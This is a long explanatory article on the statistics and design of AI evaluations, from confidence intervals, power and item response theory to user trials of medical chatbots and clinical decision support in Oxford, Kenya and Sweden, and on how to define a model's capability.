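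Pairing helps most when systems tend to get the same items wrong, as two versions of one product usually do. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how far apart two typical models must score on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance. If they each score about 50%, they must differ by 11 points when the analyst compares only their overall scores. Either pairing the questions or averaging many answers to each one reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

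### Reporting the best of many scores

Picking the highest score after a test makes a system look better than it is, just as it does for a nurse. Suppose the company tries ten sets of instructions, each on 200 messages, and all ten have a true accuracy of 90%. If the scores vary independently, the highest will typically be about 93%.

Messing cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, who found that 27 private versions of Llama 4 had been on Chatbot Arena before launch and that only the best result was published. Messing estimated that picking the best of 27 equally good versions would raise a developer's rating by about 45 points with a typical 163 votes per version, but by only about 10 with 3,464 votes, the usual number at launch. Selecting the best result therefore inflates ratings most when the test is small.

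The triage company can avoid this by using the messages its engineers work with to choose the best of its ten sets of instructions, then testing only that set on the 200 messages it has withheld.

Comparing many systems with one another causes a similar problem. Twenty systems make 190 pairs. If all 20 were equally good and the company accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm for each pair, it would expect nine or ten false differences. *evalci* (2026), a free software package, can correct for this with *Holm's procedure*, which compares each pair's *p-value* with a threshold. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two systems were equally good. The smallest p-value must be below 5% ÷ 190, the next below 5% ÷ 189, and so on until one fails. The package applies the correction to every pair, so a researcher can't leave out the comparisons that showed no difference.

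### "No difference found" and "no difference"

The *power* of a test is the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. For a paired comparison, this requires about

*n* = 7.85 × variance of the differences ÷ (difference to detect)²

In an example from Miller, detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions, so Miller suggests that new tests have at least 1,000.

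The two versions of the triage assistant disagreed on about 4% of messages. At that rate, the company would need about 3,100 messages for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point improvement, which would mean better advice on 400 of the line's 40,000 calls a year. With 600 messages, it would have only about a 23% chance.

A test that finds no difference between two systems may have been too small to detect one. To show that the systems are equivalent, a company has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. For example, if it wants to switch to a cheaper model and considers any difference under two points unimportant, the whole interval must lie between −2 and +2 points.

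| 95% interval for new score minus old | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| +0.9 to +4.1 | The new model is better |
| −3.0 to +4.0 | The test was too small to tell |
| −1.2 to +0.9 | The models are equivalent for this purpose |
| +0.3 to +1.5 | The new model is better, but by too little to matter |

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also compares two samples from the same model, which is a useful check because a test that often finds a difference between such samples is unreliable.

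### Serious errors too rare to appear

If the assistant makes no fatal mistakes in 600 calls, the formula for the standard error gives zero, as if the company could be certain that the assistant would never make one. The company should instead calculate the highest true rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures. If the rate is *p*, the chance of *n* calls without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

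With 600 calls and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5%. On a line that takes 40,000 calls a year, the assistant could still make up to 200 fatal mistakes a year. To show that the rate is below one in 2,000, the company needs 6,000 calls without a failure.

Even a much safer assistant might not pass that test. If its true failure rate were one in 20,000, it would have about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 6,000 calls. The company should therefore decide in advance what to do if it sees one failure.

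It helps to test more of the dangerous calls. If the assistant makes no fatal mistakes on 200 ambulance calls, the limit for that group is 1.5%, or 30 of its 2,000 calls a year. But the company still needs a limit for the home-care group, where nurses may have missed an emergency. The rule also assumes that graders recognize every fatal mistake and that the calls are independent, so 600 rewordings of ten cases are much weaker evidence than 600 separate calls.

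### Whether simple intervals mislead on small tests

The simple interval relies on the *central limit theorem*, the theorem that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Miller recommends it for tests with many questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept it for tests with thousands of questions but object to it for small ones.

They simulated 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true scores, and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true score. At 100 questions, the simple 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The simple intervals were also absurd for some small tests. If a system gets 18 of 20 questions right, its interval runs from 77% to 103%, and if it gets all 20 right, the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

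Bowyer and colleagues recommend the *Wilson interval*, which takes one line of code with a standard software library. It gives 70% to 97% for 18 right answers out of 20, and 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20. They also recommend *Bayesian* intervals, which start from an assumption about which scores are plausible and update it with the results. Critics object that the starting assumption is arbitrary, so Bowyer and colleagues start by treating every score from 0 to 100% as equally plausible.

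In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated tests with fewer than 100 items and also recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass-or-fail score. But for paired comparisons, a method by Bonett and Price was more dependable in the simulations than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian one. Bonett and Price's method adds two imaginary items, one won by each system, and then applies a formula much like the simple one. Arawjo warns against the popular *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing results, because its intervals were nearly always too narrow on small tests.

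The critics are right about small tests and about scores near 0 or 100%. The Wilson interval is just as easy to use, so it is a sensible default for every pass-or-fail score. On GDPval, though, it changes the margin of error by less than 0.1 points. Coverage of 92.5% instead of 95% is also a much smaller error than a standard error that is three times too small because grouped questions were treated as independent.

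Once several systems can solve some of the questions on a very hard test, comparing them takes as many questions as any other comparison. Some people think such a test needs only a few questions because nobody can guess the answers, and Wang agrees that solving one famous open problem would be impressive on its own.

### Making use of each question's difficulty

A plain average treats an easy question and a hard one alike. *Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each system together. In its simplest form,

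chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A system with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2. Evaluators can use these ability and difficulty scores to compare systems that answered different sets of questions, provided the sets share some questions or some systems answered questions from both.

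The simplest form assumes that one ability explains all the results, and that a question that is hard for one system is hard for the others. A system that knows a lot about children's illnesses but little about heart disease would break both assumptions. Wang adds that when answers vary a lot from run to run, a few questions can't give a reliable estimate of ability.

*Hierarchical models* use the fact that items belong to groups. Suppose the triage assistant gets two of five calls about pregnancy right, but about 90% of calls on most other subjects. Five calls are too few to trust the 40%. A hierarchical model moves the estimate towards the other groups' average, by an amount that depends on how much the groups usually differ. If the average counts as much as 20 extra calls, the estimate is (2 + 18) ÷ (5 + 20), or 80%. With 200 pregnancy calls at 40%, the estimate would move only to about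 45%.

This is sensible if pregnancy calls are much like the others. If they are unusually hard, the model will hide a real weakness until more results come in, so the company should test more pregnancy calls before relying on the 80%.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends Bayesian hierarchical models for expensive tests with fewer than 20 results each. These models need more checking than a simple average, and the analyst has to choose starting assumptions. They don't always change the answer. When the institute compared two AI models across several subjects, the differences were similar to those from conventional tests. The paper also treats full overlap between two intervals as a sign of equivalence. But two intervals can overlap fully because both scores are very uncertain, so it is safer to decide in advance how small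 a difference must be to count as equivalent.

Keller and colleagues tried a related method on 22 models and three benchmarks. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than a simple average, but required extra assumptions. The simple average was still valid, so an evaluator who doubts the assumptions can use it and accept a wider interval.

The method can also show where the variation comes from. NIST describes two sets of questions on which models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, models gave fairly consistent results on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On logic problems, results varied more between attempts at the same question. Repeating each question would therefore do more to reduce uncertainty for the logic problems, while adding new questions would do more for the table problems.

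The "ability" that a statistical model estimates may not be the one in the claim. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applied a similar kind of statistical model to results from a public leaderboard, and the main ability it estimated largely reflected the size of each language model. A company that used such an estimate to claim its assistant reasons well about medicine might only have shown that the assistant uses a large model.

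## Testing with users and in real service

The triage assistant could score 94% on the company's calls, beat the average nurse and still not help anyone. In the tests so far, it received a full account of each case, and a grader read its whole reply. Real users decide what to type, how much of the reply to read and whether to follow it, so the company has to test the assistant with people to learn how well it works for them.

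### An Oxford trial with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a test of this kind with 1,298 adults in Britain. Each participant read up to two of ten short medical scenarios, written as if the participant were the patient. They chose what kind of care to get, from five options ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had led to that choice. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right kind of care for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

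The researchers randomly divided people into four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth, the control group, could use whatever they normally would at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
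|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots, which implies that the control group named one somewhere between 40% and 50% of the time. The four groups were about equally good at choosing care. They chose correctly 43% of the time overall, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

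The second result matters more, because a person with bleeding around the brain needs emergency care whether or not she can name the condition. On that measure, the chatbots made no detectable difference. Even when the models were given the whole scenario directly, with no user involved, they chose the wrong kind of care more than 40% of the time.

### Where the information got lost

The researchers kept the conversations, so they could check how far the right answer got.

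| Stage | Share with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model reads the full scenario | 94.9% |
| The model mentions one while talking to a user | about 69% |
| The user names one in the final answer | under 34.5% |

The first drop occurred partly because users gave incomplete information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opening messages left out important symptoms, which a doctor would have asked about, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later.

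The second drop was larger. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. Users listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two users sent very similar descriptions of bleeding around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

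This breakdown would be more useful to the triage company than the overall result, because the two drops need different fixes. If users leave out symptoms, the assistant should ask more questions. If users get the right advice but then choose something else, the assistant should give one clear recommendation instead of a list of possibilities.

### Why cheaper tests missed the problem

Bean and colleagues also checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted these failures. The first was a set of 236 MedQA exam questions about the same conditions. The models nearly always scored higher on these questions than people did with the models' help. In several cases, models scored above 80% while users scored below 20%. The exam scores also didn't predict which scenarios would give users trouble. Unlike users' messages, exam questions come with the relevant facts already picked out.

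The second test replaced the participants with a model that played the patient, talked to the chatbot and then answered the two questions. These simulated patients chose the right care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much better than real people did. They also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did. Their scores only weakly predicted the scenarios in which real people would struggle to choose the right care, and didn't predict at all where they would struggle to name conditions.

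A likely reason is that the model playing the patient had the scenario in its instructions and could restate it fluently. A real patient may leave out a stiff neck because she doesn't know it matters. Simulated users can still reveal crude faults, such as an assistant that never asks about age. But before the company relies on them for anything more, it should check that they make the mistakes its real users make.

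The trial ran from August to October 2024, and its three models are now out of date. Newer models would almost certainly do better alone, and their questions to users may also be better, so the 34.5% is not a reliable figure for current chatbots. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between how well a model does alone and how well people do with its help. The participants also weren't ill. Someone with real chest pain might describe it better than someone working from a paragraph of text, or might panic and describe it worse.

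A company can repeat such a test with its current model quite cheaply. The researchers paid each of the 1,298 participants £2.25, less than £3,000 in total.

### Kenyan primary care, from written cases to patients

Several groups of researchers have studied AI advice in Kenyan primary care, and their studies get progressively closer to the patient.

The AI models did much better than doctors on the written cases. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 51 doctors and five models to 507 cases written by Kenyan nurses. Six family physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, without knowing who had written them. For agreement with medical guidelines, the doctors averaged 2.86 and the models between 4.25 and 4.72. The doctors also left out critical information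 much more often than the models.

The comparison was uneven, though, as Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge. More than half of the doctors had less than a year's experience. They wrote by hand, as if advising a nurse who already knew the basics, and their typical answer was 100 words. The models had instructions to answer as a professor of primary healthcare, and their typical answers ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. Length alone may have raised their ratings. The study shows that the models have a lot of relevant medical knowledge, but it can't show how much better they would do than doctors with the same instructions.

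Good advice also has to change what a clinician does. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examines this at Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. In 2024, these clinicians could press a button to get a model's comments on their notes. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits and found that the advice followed local guidelines 99% of the time, but clinicians changed nothing in response in 62% of visits. The model gave harmful advice in 115 visits, and clinicians adopted it at least partly in 67 of them (58%). Harmful advice therefore got into the notes at a higher rate than advice in general, though a follow-up found no harm to patients.

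Penda then rebuilt the tool, which it calls AI Consult, to read the clinician's notes in the background during every visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician has to acknowledge a red one before going on. Penda gave the new version to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. Independent physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about 55 fewer per 1,000 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool.

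However, the raters saw only notes, and the tool encourages clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The largest improvement, 32%, was in taking the patient's history, where it is hardest to tell whether clinicians examined the patient better or just wrote more down. Better note-taking can't so easily explain why clinicians with the tool also prescribed fewer wrong medicines. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

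Patients reported little difference. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the tool group and 4.3% of the others weren't feeling better, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Only about 38% of patients answered the follow-up call. Whether patients go elsewhere for treatment can also be a misleading measure of their care. Those given inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

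Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed patients more closely to see whether they did better. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Staff who didn't know which group a patient was in phoned on days 3 and 14 and lost track of only 90 patients.

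Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the tool group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08.

### Why the two results point in opposite directions

The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an *odds ratio* compares the odds in two groups. For an event as rare as this one, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two rates, so 0.77 means about 23% fewer failures with the tool. The crude failure rate, however, was slightly higher with the tool (2.2% versus 2.0%).

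This can happen when one group has a larger share of its patients at clinics where treatment often fails. Suppose there are only two clinics, and one sees sicker patients.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with milder cases | 35 failures in 3,500 patients (1.0%) | 12 in 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 60 in 1,500 (4.0%) | 112 in 3,500 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 95 in 5,000 (1.9%) | 124 in 5,000 (2.5%) |

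The tool cuts failures by a fifth at each clinic, but the tool group has more failures overall because most of its patients are at the clinic with sicker patients. If half of each group had been at each clinic, the failure rates would have been 2.5% without the tool and 2.0% with it.

The groups in the real trial were uneven in this way. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the tool group and 401 in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues don't state this explanation explicitly, and differences between individual clinicians may also have contributed, but it is probably a large part of the answer. Random assignment balances groups well when there are thousands of units, but this trial had only 103 clinicians, spread over 16 clinics. Randomizing separately within each clinic, as Penda did for the earlier study, reduces such imbalances.

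The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it compares patients at the same clinics. The adjustment was part of the main analysis, so it wasn't added in response to a disappointing result. But the interval includes 1, so the trial didn't establish a benefit. In absolute terms, the estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

### How many patients such a trial needs

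The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Few tools halve the failure rate of a whole clinic, so it is worth working out what a smaller effect would take. For 80% statistical power, the number of patients needed in each group is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, this is 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) ÷ 0.005², or about 10,800. Patients of the same clinician also tend to have similar results, so the number has to rise by the design effect, which the researchers assumed to be 1.5.

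| Fall in treatment failure | Patients per group | With a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| 2.0% to 1.7% | 31,700 | 47,500 |

With about 4,700 patients in each group, the trial was large enough to detect a halving of the rate, but had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall to 1.5%. Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer still, with 14 in the tool group and 17 in the control group. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* estimates that detecting a modest effect on such outcomes might take more than 100,000 patients.

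### Better notes and better health

A *process measure* records how well people do the work, such as whether a clinician wrote down a sensible diagnosis, while an *outcome measure* records what happened to the patient. In the Kenyan trial, the process measures improved clearly. Physicians reviewed 2,000 sets of notes, and the odds that the diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it.

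The outcome result could come from a tool that improves only paperwork, but also from one that helps patients. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better even if the diagnosis is wrong, so preventing errors may change few outcomes. If the tool prevents 55 diagnostic errors per 1,000 visits, as in the earlier study, and one in 20 of those errors would have led to treatment failure, it prevents about three failures per 1,000 patients. That would lower the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.7%, which would be worth four cents per patient, but this trial would probably have missed it.

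The one in 20 is a guess, though, and if the true figure is one in 500, the tool hardly helps anyone. A process measure is good evidence of benefit only when other research has shown that improving it also improves outcomes. How soon a heart attack patient gets a proven drug is a measure of that kind, but the length of a note isn't.

Process measures are still the quickest way to find out why a tool isn't working. In the first weeks at Penda, clinicians who had the tool left about as many red alerts unresolved as those for whom it ran silently. The tool was often too slow, and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy. Penda sped up the tool, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors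 grew from 4% to 13%.

A test in the first month would therefore have underrated the tool. But only one group received the coaching, so the 13% is the effect of the tool and the coaching together. A clinic that buys the software without the coaching may not get the same result.

### Mammography, where the outcome is easier to measure

The strongest trial of AI in medicine so far studied a much narrower task, reading breast X-rays. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 Swedish women who were randomly assigned to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, AI decided whether each scan needed one radiologist or two, and also helped the radiologists detect cancers, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported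 Mammography Screening*.

The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but chance could explain the difference because the counts were only about 82 and 93 cancers. A rough 95% interval based on these counts runs from 35% fewer cancers with AI to 19% more.

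The trial still succeeded, because the researchers had set out to show that AI-supported reading was *non-inferior*, meaning not worse by more than a margin they had fixed in advance. That is enough for a hospital short of radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI-supported method cut the work of reading scans by 44%, so it would have been worth adopting even if it had found exactly the same cancers.

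Screening also caught more cancers with AI, 80.5% compared with 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms. The difference in detection was statistically significant, but it needs careful interpretation because the percentage is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Based on the published rates, screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the 75 would therefore not have turned up as interval cancers.

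Finding the extra cancers early helps with any that are dangerous and would otherwise have been caught at the next screening, but it leads to needless treatment for any that would never have harmed the woman. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. Only longer follow-up can show how many lives the earlier diagnoses save.

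AI is easier to test in a trial of mammography than in one like the Kenyan clinics' trial. In mammography, the AI does the same job on every scan, trained radiologists use its output, and a missed cancer often becomes obvious within two years. The tool in Kenya had to help with everything from coughs to chest pain, and most patients recovered anyway. The triage assistant's job is more like the one in Kenya, so the company shouldn't expect a trial of a few thousand users to give a result as clear as the Swedish one.

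### Developers who won't work without AI

Trials also need people willing to work without the system. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes how this became a problem in software development. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced developers and took 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. It randomly chose whether a developer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39% longer. The trial became famous partly because the developers believed that AI was speeding them up.

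METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. For developers from the first trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that many developers now refuse to work without AI, so they won't take part in a trial that might require it.

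Those who do take part can still hold back the tasks they least want to do without AI, and this can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the other five, so the total falls from 40 hours to 25, a 38% reduction. If the developer keeps four of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the remaining six take 24 hours without AI and 21 with it, and the trial finds a reduction of only 13%.

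In February 2026, METR said that AI was probably speeding developers up by late 2025, possibly by much more than it had estimated, and that it was redesigning the study. Developers' reports of large gains aren't enough to confirm this, since their impressions were wrong in the first trial.

The triage company may run into the same problem. If most people already ask a chatbot about their symptoms, a control group that has to avoid chatbots will be hard to recruit and unlike ordinary users. The company can still let its control group use whatever they normally would, as the Oxford researchers did. The trial would then measure whether the assistant is better than the AI people already have, rather than whether it is better than no AI. That comparison is more useful to a company deciding whether to launch another assistant.

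### Testing people and AI together

Most evaluations test AI systems alone, even though people will use many of them as helpers. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, want researchers to measure both how well a system performs alone and how well people perform with its help. They hope this would also encourage developers to build systems that help workers instead of replacing them. Simple arithmetic supports their argument about measurement, which doesn't depend on that hope.

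Suppose a nurse is right about 80% of calls and the assistant about 85%, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 68% of calls, both are wrong on 3%, and exactly one is right on the other 29%. With the assistant's help, the nurse gets 97% of calls right if she always believes whichever is right when they disagree, but only 68% if she always believes whichever is wrong. Their separate scores are the same in both cases, so those scores can't show whether the assistant helps.

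Real teams can end up near the bottom of that range. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and the AI alone outperformed them in both cases. The company can find out how its nurses respond to the assistant's advice by asking them to record a decision before and after seeing it. If the advice changes 40 decisions from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong, it helps on balance, and the company can study the 10 to see what to fix.

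A team test needs at least three groups: people alone, the system alone, and people using the system. Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with software, where tests can check much of the work. They would compare people who work alongside the AI with people who hand over a task and review the result later. They would also test people without AI, before and after they had used it, to see whether their skills had changed. A single session can't show much about changes in skill, which matter to a hospital that expects its nurses to take over when the assistant fails.

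The main objection to such tests is that they are slow and expensive. Kulveit and colleagues reply that not every version of a model needs one. They propose cheap benchmarks for every version, simulated people for trying out designs, and real participants for systems close to launch. The use of simulated people is the weak point, because simulated patients in the Oxford study predicted the behaviour of real ones badly. Kulveit and colleagues accept that simulated people lack much of the tiredness, bias and variety of real ones, and would use them only for early screening.

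People also vary in skill and in how well they use AI, which makes results harder to repeat. A larger sample helps, as does having the same people work both with and without the system. But buyers need to know about some of this variation. If an assistant helps confident typists but confuses everyone else, an average over both groups would hide that fault.

Results are also often out of date by the time they appear. The Oxford trial came out 16 months after its last conversation, and the Kenyan trial 11 months after it enrolled its last patient. Yet collecting the data took only about eight weeks in Oxford and twelve in Kenya. Most of the delay came from analysis, writing and review, and a company or health service that runs its own trial can act on the results much sooner.

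A health service can also run the trial as part of the launch. Few services can give a new tool to everyone on the same day, so they can choose at random who gets it first, as Penda did, and compare the groups during the rollout. When a new model comes out, the service can give it to a random half of users and keep the rest on the old one. Each comparison has fewer users than one long trial would, so it may miss small differences, but the results will be about a model that people are still using.

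## From task results to claims about general capability

A trial like the ones in Kenya shows how one tool did with particular clinicians and patients. Companies usually want to claim something broader, such as that their system "can do triage". Suppose the triage assistant gives the right advice on 160 of 200 test messages, or 80%. Its developers might then make any of three statements.

| Statement | Evidence it needs |
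|---|---|
| It scored 80% on these messages | Correct marking and a record of the settings |
| It gives good triage advice to this health service's users | A random sample of their conversations, a margin of error, a standard for "good" and a test with real users |
| It has the capability to judge how urgently people need care | Success with other illnesses, wordings and places, and signs that it succeeds by responding to the symptoms |

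The statement about users can be true even when the one about capability is false, because an assistant might rely on a shortcut that happens to work for everyone who contacts this service. The reverse is also possible, since a capable model can do badly in a confusing app.

A single average is weak evidence of capability because it can hide very different results. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items, which it calls capability slices. Suppose 150 of the 200 messages are about adults and 50 are about children. If the assistant is right on 143 of the messages about adults and 17 of those about children, it scores 95% for adults and 34% for children, and its overall score of 80% describes neither group. A single wrong answer about a child would be much weaker evidence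 of a problem than the 34% score, because it could come from ambiguous wording, bad luck or a fault in the marking program.

### Reliable success when the system "tries"

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, explain capability with the example of a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He could be right about one vase by luck, so to have the ability he has to be right reliably. If he makes mistakes in a dark room, he may still have the ability. And if he has memorized which of the test vases are forgeries, he could be right about all of them without having the ability.

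Their definition deals with all of these cases. A model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, including the wording of the prompt and the settings, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". A model "tries" to do a task when aiming at the task is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't imply that the model has intentions.

To test whether a model got a correct answer by doing the task, an evaluator changes the input and checks that the output changes only if the change affects the correct answer. A model that answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34 should give a different answer for 24 + 34, but the same answer when asked for "the sum of 23 and 34". If the prompt also tells the model to answer 57 whatever the question is, and the model follows that instruction, it will still answer 57 for 24 + 34, which shows that it didn't get its first answer by adding.

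Harding and Sharadin cite BERT, an early language model from Google. BERT scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises, largely because it used simple rules, such as accepting a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did much worse on examples that researchers wrote to make those rules give the wrong answer.

The triage company could change the symptom in the message from the man with the tight chest to a sore knee, and check that the advice changes, then change only his name or add spelling mistakes, and check that it stays the same. An assistant that sends everyone to hospital would get every emergency right but fail this test, because its advice doesn't depend on the symptoms.

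Harding and Sharadin propose that evaluators run many test items under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs where the model wasn't trying, and check how often it succeeded on the rest. Suppose the assistant answers 40 of the 200 messages with the same stock paragraph about seeing a doctor within a day. That advice is right for 16 of the 40, and the assistant is right on 144 of the other 160. If evaluators discard the 40 stock answers, the assistant's success rate is 90%, although users get the right advice for only 80% of all 200 messages.

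The 90% is useful to an engineer, who now knows that removing the stock paragraph could help a lot. A hospital should use the 80%, because its patients can't discard the replies where the assistant wasn't trying. The company also has to set its test for "trying" in advance, as Harding and Sharadin recommend, or it could explain away every embarrassing failure. They also advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of items.

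Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has a capability even if it succeeds under only one set of conditions. That suits someone worried about misuse, since a determined person may find those conditions. A buyer needs to know something narrower, and Harding and Sharadin allow for this by fixing the conditions to the ones users will actually get.

They acknowledge that the test has limits. In translation, almost any change to the input matters, so there may be no irrelevant change to try. The test also can't separate two explanations that predict the same behavior in every case. This matters little for triage, because a patient needs correct advice and has little reason to care whether the model "really" understands chest pain.

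### When a failure is misleading

Psychologists distinguish *competence*, what someone knows or can do, from *performance*, what they do on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines and illustrates it with infants. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when psychologists show them an object that seems to float, they stare at it longer, as if surprised. Apparently they know that things fall, but drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

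Sometimes the failure remains after researchers remove the obstacle. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that may just be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar. This is much better evidence that he lacked the capacity for language than his failure to speak would have been.

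Evaluators of AI are usually quick to suspect that a success came from memorization, but they tend to take failures at face value. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, call the second habit *auxiliary oversight*, because evaluators overlook causes of failure unrelated to the ability being tested. They describe a study in which people beat language models at handling sentences with several nested clauses. The people, unlike the models, had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

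A model may also fail because it had too little computation, as happened on FrontierMath, or because two processes inside it interfere with each other. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments on small networks that learned a form of addition. The networks had already developed a general method, but answers they had memorized earlier interfered with it until later in training.

This reasoning could be used to excuse any failure. The best safeguard is to remove the suspected obstacle and run the test again, as the researchers did with Nim. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped missing the asthma emergency once it could answer in its own words, which was good evidence that the answer format had caused the failures. Without such a retest, the claim that a system could have succeeded under better conditions is only a guess.

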